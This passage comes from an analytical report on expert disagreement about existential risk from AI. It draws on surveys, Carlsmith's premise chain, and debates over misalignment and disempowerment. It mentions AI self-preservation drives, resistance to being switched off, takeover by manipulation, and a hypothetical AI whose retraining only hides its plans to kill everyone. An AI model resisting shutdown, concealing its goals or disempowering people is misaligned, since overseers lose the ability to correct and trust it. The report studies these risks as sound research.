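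Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast year for a 50% chance of automating all tasks moved from 2060 to 2047, but the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9% and the median stayed at 5%. If timelines were a major influence on how worried researchers are, one might expect shorter timelines to raise these probabilities. The results are only weak evidence against a link, because most of the respondents were new and other events in 2023, such as governments starting to discuss AI regulation, could have reassured people.

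Estimates differed by region on some questions but not others. Researchers with a first degree from Asia expected all tasks to be automated about 11 years earlier than the others did. Their median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 10%, compared with 5% for those educated in Europe or North America. But on the question about long-run outcomes, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% for both Asia and North America.

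A better test would be to correlate each respondent's date with their own risk estimate. Grace and colleagues have published the anonymised answers, so anyone could do this for the many respondents who answered both questions.

### Tools or agents?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, set out to explain the disagreement rather than measure its size. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the AI conference NeurIPS, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Most were academics, and most of the few safety researchers had been on the same fellowship in Cambridge. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

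The answers formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AIs won't have goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. This is further evidence that views on different premises are correlated, which the risk models built on Carlsmith's chain leave out.

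All the statements use the same scale, so the premises can also be roughly compared. Five of the nine statements are below. The gaps and the matches to premises are this report's additions. The standard deviation measures how much answers varied across all respondents.

| Statement (shortened) | Closest premise | Standard deviation | Safety researchers' mean | Academics' mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
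| AGI is too far away to worry about | Timelines | 1.31 | 1.86 | 3.18 | 1.32 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | Misalignment | 1.07 | 2.57 | 3.09 | 0.52 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | Misalignment | 1.03 | 3.71 | 3.35 | 0.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | Disempowerment | 1.32 | 1.29 | 2.93 | 1.64 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | Overall risk | 1.19 | 1.57 | 3.27 | 1.70 |

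Safety researchers and academics differed only slightly on whether advanced AI will want to preserve itself, but far more on whether people could switch it off. Similarly, the Good Judgment superforecasters accepted the premise of misalignment more readily than Carlsmith did but doubted that misalignment would lead to disempowerment.

The comparison is only suggestive. Judging by the averages, only seven or eight safety researchers answered. The five-point scale measures agreement, not probability, and an extreme statement containing "always" may divide people more than a cautious one would. The statement about switching off AI also depends partly on misalignment, since an AI without the goal of staying on wouldn't resist.

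Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that Garfinkel and Thorstad had questioned. Among those who knew a fair amount about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

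Researchers who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to believe that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. The belief could also affect familiarity, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

Field tested whether reading would change people's minds by giving each respondent one of four short passages. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by Russell and one by Aschenbrenner, who had reviewed Carlsmith's report. The fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. None of the passages had a clear effect. A few minutes of reading is a weak intervention, but the weeks of debate organised by the Forecasting Research Institute hadn't changed many minds either.

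The 2023 AI Impacts survey found a similar association. The median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little about it. The paper reports a much larger difference on the question about long-run outcomes, where 71% of people who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines put an extremely bad outcome above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But it also gives a median of 5% for people who had thought more, which is impossible if 71% of the same group answered above 10%. The smaller difference, 9% against 5%, is therefore safer to rely on.

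### Has the disagreement narrowed?

Experts and superforecasters now disagree less about when advanced AI will arrive. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median date was 14 years later than the experts'. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's 2026 forecasts, it was three years earlier. This comparison is rough because the two exercises defined the milestone differently and involved different people.

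A question that the panel answered twice, about AI's impact on society by 2040, provides better evidence. Its scale runs up to 10, where 7 is comparable to credit cards, 8 to electricity and 10 to the rise of humans. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the mean among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Among superforecasters it rose from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups halved, from 0.36 to 0.17. The public's mean hardly changed, so it ended up further from the experts' mean.

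Average forecasts can converge while individual forecasts stay just as far apart. About three-quarters of the panel members stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% raised it and 11% lowered it by more than a point. In the AI Impacts surveys, the 2023 forecast has a narrower margin of error than the 2022 one, but Grace and colleagues attribute this to the larger sample and say respondents' predictions had not converged.

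The general movement towards earlier dates is much clearer. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which reviews estimates from five groups of experts, found that every group had shortened its timelines in recent years. The trend continued in 2024 in the follow-up survey described in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

When people expect advanced AI sooner, they can appear to agree more about Carlsmith's timelines premise even if their underlying disagreement hasn't changed. Suppose two people once gave APS systems by 2070 a 30% and a 60% chance, and now give them 80% and 93%. The ratio between their answers has fallen from 2 to about 1.2, so timelines now contribute much less to the difference in their overall risk estimates. But the gap in log-odds has barely changed, from 1.3 to 1.2.

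Actual progress may push forecast dates even earlier. In spring 2026, the panel's median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, METR's estimate for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model was already 3.1 hours.

Risk estimates have not converged in the same way. The share of researchers giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, but the median didn't move. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, the tournament's AI experts gave a median of 12% in 2022, and the panel's experts gave 2% or 10% in 2026, depending on the speed of progress. These are different experts, so the lower figures don't show that anyone became less worried, but they suggest that shorter timelines have not much raised experts'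 estimates of the risk.

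## Does the wording of the premises decide where disagreement shows up?

The wording largely decides where disagreement shows up. The premises on misalignment, high-impact failure and disempowerment overlap, so people can record the same doubt under any of them. Merging the three gives a much steadier result. Together they account for about two-thirds of the variation among Carlsmith's reviewers, even when Thorstad is excluded, while timelines account for a fifth. The share for timelines depends on the 2070 deadline.

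### One premise, several questions

The misalignment premise is the hardest of the six to interpret. At a workshop on the Analytica model, several participants wanted to separate how likely people are to build misaligned APS systems from how hard it is to build aligned ones. Someone might think alignment is very hard but expect developers to spot a misaligned system and shelve it. Under Carlsmith's wording, that person should give the premise a low probability, because a system that developers know is misaligned isn't attractive to deploy. If they remembered the premise as "alignment is hard", they would give it a high probability.

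The participants took the premise to mean that at least one APS system would be misaligned. Aligned systems might also exist, and people could use them for defence. Anyone answering the next premise, on high-impact failure, has to average over very different futures, including some where aligned AI helps contain the misaligned systems and some where every system is misaligned. Two people who agree completely about misalignment can give different answers on high-impact failure because they picture different futures.

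Even one person's answer can change with the format. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave misalignment 95% in the three-premise version of the argument, then 90% when he tried the six-premise version off the cuff. The only added assumption was that there would be strong incentives to build APS systems, which he considered certain. His overall risk estimate fell from 77% to 69%.

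The word "misalignment" can also refer to a whole risk instead of a step towards one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, found more disagreement about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and the centralisation of power than about some other risks, and noted that the first three have no historical base rates. But an expert who rates misalignment as a minor risk may think that it won't happen, or that people would cope if it did. Only the first is a doubt about Carlsmith's third premise. Froolow's survey did ask about that premise, but respondents understood "alignment" in different ways.

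Definitions were a minor source of disagreement about existential risk in one study of podcast interviews. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) examines Lex Fridman's interviews with his guests. The 2026 version uses language models to extract each guest's reasoning, including unstated assumptions, and compares 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones. A disagreement counts as a root if settling another one wouldn't make it disappear. About 40% of the roots concerned what causes what, 26% concerned forecasts, and only about 4% concerned definitions.

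This is fairly good evidence that the dispute isn't mainly about what words mean, though podcast guests are an unusual group and language models may miss unstated definitions. A real disagreement could still show up under the wrong premise in a questionnaire.

### Where does a doubt go?

When Soares gave his own answers, he had in mind a more dangerous kind of system than Carlsmith's APS systems. He suspected that as a result "more of our disagreement is shunted into question (2)", the question about misalignment.

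His reasons for the 95% are also largely about people. He thought the premise required only that alignment be too hard to solve between the first team building a sufficiently capable system and somebody deploying one. In one story he imagined, a company's AI draws up plans to kill everyone, and the company retrains it until the plans no longer appear, ignores warnings that this has only hidden the problem, and carries on. In another, a government has already copied the system, so the developers decide that releasing their own version is safer. Carlsmith found the second story easy to imagine, but thought that plans to kill everyone would cause much more alarm than the first story assumes. This disagreement about how sensibly people would behave therefore appeared under the alignment premise, whereas Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo recorded a similar one under disempowerment.

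Doubts about how fast AI will improve also have no obvious place among the premises. Koçak and colleagues compared the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks the risks are manageable, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control is impossible. One root of their disagreement was whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and four other disagreements followed from it. In Carlsmith's scheme, gradual progress could lower the probability of misalignment (because researchers have time to learn), high-impact failure (because small accidents come first) or disempowerment (because defences improve too).

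Workshop participants also thought the trillion-dollar threshold fit poorly with a takeover by manipulation and economic pressure, or one in which people hand over power legally. They wondered whether defence spending would count as damage. Someone who expects a quiet takeover could give high-impact failure a low probability and still be very worried. Carlsmith thinks practically any existential catastrophe scenario includes a trillion dollars of damage at some point, which is reasonable if losing control of the world counts as damage.

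### Merging the three premises

One way to avoid these problems is to multiply each reviewer's answers on misalignment, high-impact failure and disempowerment. The product is the probability that misaligned AI disempowers humanity by 2070, given that APS systems are feasible and there are strong incentives to build them.

Anonymous 1 and Aschenbrenner have similar merged answers, 7% and 5%, even though their separate answers differ by a factor of 2 on misalignment, 6.5 on high-impact failure and 4.5 on disempowerment.

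Among the nine reviewers with complete estimates, the merged answers run from 0.00015% (Thorstad) to 64% (Kokotajlo). Without Thorstad, the lowest is Garfinkel's 2.3%, and the highest is about 28 times that. For the same eight people, the highest answer on timelines is 3.6 times the lowest.

The merged premise's variance share is the sum of the three separate shares, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. For all nine reviewers, it is 90%, compared with 1% for timelines. Without Thorstad, the figures are 67% and 20%. The next table shows how much each share changes when any one of the remaining eight reviewers is also excluded. All calculations in this section are original.

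| Premise | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 15% | 23% |
| Misalignment | 12% | 29% |
| High-impact failure | 11% | 27% |
| Disempowerment | 18% | 28% |
| Last three merged | 63% | 74% |

Misalignment and disempowerment can each rank first or last among the three premises, depending on which reviewer is removed. The merged premise always ranks first, and timelines never reaches half its share, because removing a reviewer mostly shifts disagreement among the three. Without Garfinkel, for example, misalignment's share falls by 13 percentage points, but high-impact failure's share rises by about 7.

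Adding people makes little difference either. The merged share is 66% with Soares's quick six-premise answers included, and 63% with Wallace included instead, assuming he considered disempowerment certain to be a catastrophe. The three premises together account for about 81% of the variation among the Good Judgment superforecasters, or 88% without the two lowest totals.

Part of this lead comes from merging three premises into one. If all six premises mattered equally, any three would account for 50%, so the reviewers' 67% is only moderately above what we should expect. The superforecasters' 81% is stronger evidence.

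Which premises are merged also affects where disagreement shows up. Carlsmith's own three-premise version keeps misalignment separate and combines everything after it. With that grouping, misalignment accounts for 48% of the variation among all nine reviewers and the combined later premises for 43%. Without Thorstad, the shares are 25% and 53%. A chain with two premises on alignment and one on everything afterwards would probably have made alignment look more important.

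### What a deadline does

Carlsmith's argument counts only catastrophes by 2070, so a reviewer who expects APS systems in 2080 gets a low total even if they think those systems will be very dangerous. A later deadline reduces this effect. In the tournament, the AI experts' probability that Bostrom would say AGI exists was 2.2 times the superforecasters' with a 2050 deadline, but only 1.2 times with a 2100 deadline.

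Assuming that APS systems arrive by 2070 removes the timelines premise. Wallace's answers multiply to 1.7% and Kokotajlo's to 44%, a 25-fold difference. If APS systems were certain to be feasible by 2070, their totals would be 17% and 57%, about a threefold difference. So most of their disagreement, measured on a log scale, is about timelines.

For the eight reviewers other than Thorstad who gave complete estimates, the same assumption reduces the variance of the logged totals by about a third. The reduction is larger than the 20% share for timelines because reviewers who gave low answers on timelines also tended to give low answers elsewhere. High-impact failure accounts for 30% of the remaining variance, misalignment for 27% and disempowerment for 26%.

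The deadline still affects the later premises, since the AI also has to finish taking over by 2070. But it can't fully explain the disagreement about disempowerment, because Froolow's survey had no deadline and the answers on that step still differed widely.

### Do long chains make the risk look too small?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for making almost anything look improbable by splitting it into many steps, giving each a modest probability and multiplying the probabilities. In 2015, for example, Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assigning him roughly even odds at each of six hurdles.

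In his comments, Soares worried that Carlsmith's 5% mostly reflected the method of multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. If someone trying to sound reasonably unsure gives each step about 50%, six steps produce 1.6% and three produce 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's estimate lies between the two.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, raises the same objection to a more recent estimate by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. The blogger gives a 10% chance that nobody ever builds artificial superintelligence. If somebody does, there is a 70% chance that ordinary training aligns it. If that fails, better methods have a 70% chance of working. If they fail too, people have a 60% chance of shutting AI down after a near miss, and otherwise there is a 20% chance that AI can't overpower humanity anyway. This leaves

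0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%.

Alignment appears twice in this chain. If the blogger had asked only once whether alignment would fail and given the same 30%, the total would have been 8.6%. The extra step may be justified, since there could be two chances to get alignment right, but it makes alignment the blogger's main reason for optimism.

Harms follows Yudkowsky in separating three mistakes. People don't update enough on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened, they overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%. The blogger replies that he did assume at each stage that the earlier steps had happened, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting how many things must be true for a story to happen.

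Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the correct result if the probabilities are correct, so the fallacy lies in the numbers people choose. Harms shows that the fallacy can exaggerate a risk as well as understate it. If someone gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because 99% sounds reasonable for any one year, the implied chance of extinction over the century is 63%.

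Carlsmith replied to Soares that some claims do require many things to be true, such as being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. If a hidden factor makes several steps likely to happen together, he would rather make that factor a premise. His candidates included very fast AI progress and general incompetence in civilisation's response. He was also considering changing his answer on disempowerment, because people might lose control too in worlds with a trillion dollars of damage.

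One test is to compare the total people get by multiplying with the total they give directly.

| Who | Multiplied | Direct | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% | 1.5 |
| Good Judgment panel | 0.2% | 1% | 5 |
| Froolow's respondents | 18.7% | 23.2% | 1.2 |
| Froolow's self-described experts | 29.6% | 39.1% | 1.3 |

The direct estimate is higher every time, as we would expect from the fallacy. However, the multiplied figures for the panel and for *'Dissolving' AI Risk* come from medians and averages, which may explain some of the gap. The other eight complete reviewers gave totals very close to the products of their answers, probably because they multiplied to get them, so we can't tell from those totals whether the method skewed their estimates.

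The size of the correction matters less here than which premise it applies to, because that could change the ranking. Suppose the panel's 1% is right and the forecasters erred only on disempowerment, perhaps because they didn't fully imagine a world where the first four premises had come true. Their median for disempowerment would then have to be about 24% instead of 5%. The gap with Carlsmith's 40% would shrink from a factor of 8 to 1.7, and high-impact failure would become the premise with the widest ratio. Nobody knows whether the correction does apply to disempowerment.

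For Kokotajlo, by contrast, raising any one answer to 100% would still leave his total below 60%, so the rest of his 65% must come from several premises or from routes outside the chain. Lifland accounted for such routes by giving two estimates, 30% for a catastrophe that satisfies all six premises and 35–40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI.

### What if survival is the hard part?

Soares and Lifland also object to treating catastrophe as the outcome that needs every condition to hold. In Carlsmith's chain, catastrophe requires six things to happen, and humanity survives if any one of them doesn't. Soares instead supposes that humanity survives until 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and handle it competently. Someone trying to sound reasonably unsure might give these conditions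 probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares used these numbers to show that the same modest style of answering can produce a very high risk, and didn't offer them as his own estimates.

Lifland compares the problem to a strategy board game, where good players look for positions from which they are likely to win. For AI, such a position would be one where no company or government will deploy a system that disempowers humanity. Carlsmith's premises tend to focus readers on whether a particular system will go wrong, so readers can easily forget how many developers would all have to avoid the same mistake.

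Carlsmith found Soares's framing helpful, but replied that the three conditions aren't strictly necessary. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and mediocre researchers might solve an easy problem. He agreed with Lifland that it matters whether every developer avoids disaster, though he thought a full account of how humanity reaches a good future would bring in too many other issues, such as people misusing aligned AI. The workshop participants thought Carlsmith's structure leans towards optimism, but that simply reversing it would lean towards pessimism. That seems right to me as arithmetic, since multiplying the probabilities in either chain makes its final outcome look unlikely.

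Reversing the chain of premises to estimate survival instead of catastrophe would change which reviewer contributes most to the variance. Thorstad accounts for 77% of the variance in the nine reviewers' log probabilities of catastrophe. With log probabilities of survival, his share falls to 6%, because a risk of almost zero and a risk of 1% both mean near-certain survival, while Kokotajlo's share rises to 60%.

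Nobody has asked the reviewers about premises for survival, so we can't calculate each premise's share of the variance. As a rough substitute, we can put the reviewers' extreme answers for each premise into Carlsmith's chain and see how many percentage points the chance of survival changes. Disempowerment changes it by 12.1 points, misalignment by 10.3, timelines by 7.0 and high-impact failure by 6.7. The order is the same without Thorstad's answers, with disempowerment at 9.6 points and misalignment at 8.3.

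Timelines could matter more to pessimists in a chain of premises about survival, because someone who considers alignment nearly hopeless has little to hope for except more time. Soares gave humanity a 23% chance of survival in his three-premise version, and 15 of those 23 points come from the possibility that APS systems won't arrive by 2070.

### Who took part

Groups recruited because they hold opposite conclusions, like the sceptics and concerned participants in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, must differ on at least one premise. This selection widens the gap between them, but it doesn't necessarily change which premise contributes most to it. If the logarithms of people's answers roughly follow bell curves, the gap on a log scale, however large, should divide among the premises in proportion to their shares of the variance in the wider population. For example,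 if one premise accounts for 60% of the variance and the others for 40% combined, two groups whose overall estimates differ by a factor of 100 would differ by a factor of about 16 on the first premise and about 6 on the others combined.

Real recruitment also selects people who hold their views for particular reasons. Many of the concerned participants were AI safety researchers, who are more likely than most people to have chosen their careers because they think alignment is hard. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, who may have built their records partly by giving low probabilities to unprecedented events. The concerned group's interest in cruxes about alignment could therefore partly reflect their work. Froolow's finding that experts and non-experts differ mainly on disempowerment could also partly reflect who was recruited.

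The disagreements within the Good Judgment panel are less likely to reflect how respondents were selected, because its members qualified through their forecasting records, not their views on AI. In that panel, timelines explained almost none of the variation in total risk estimates, while high-impact failure and disempowerment explained most of it. Open Philanthropy chose Carlsmith's reviewers in a different way, and the three merged premises still account for a large share of their disagreement. The ranking of those three premises is not reliable, because it depends on whether Open Philanthropy happened to ask Thorstad, Garfinkel or Aschenbrenner.
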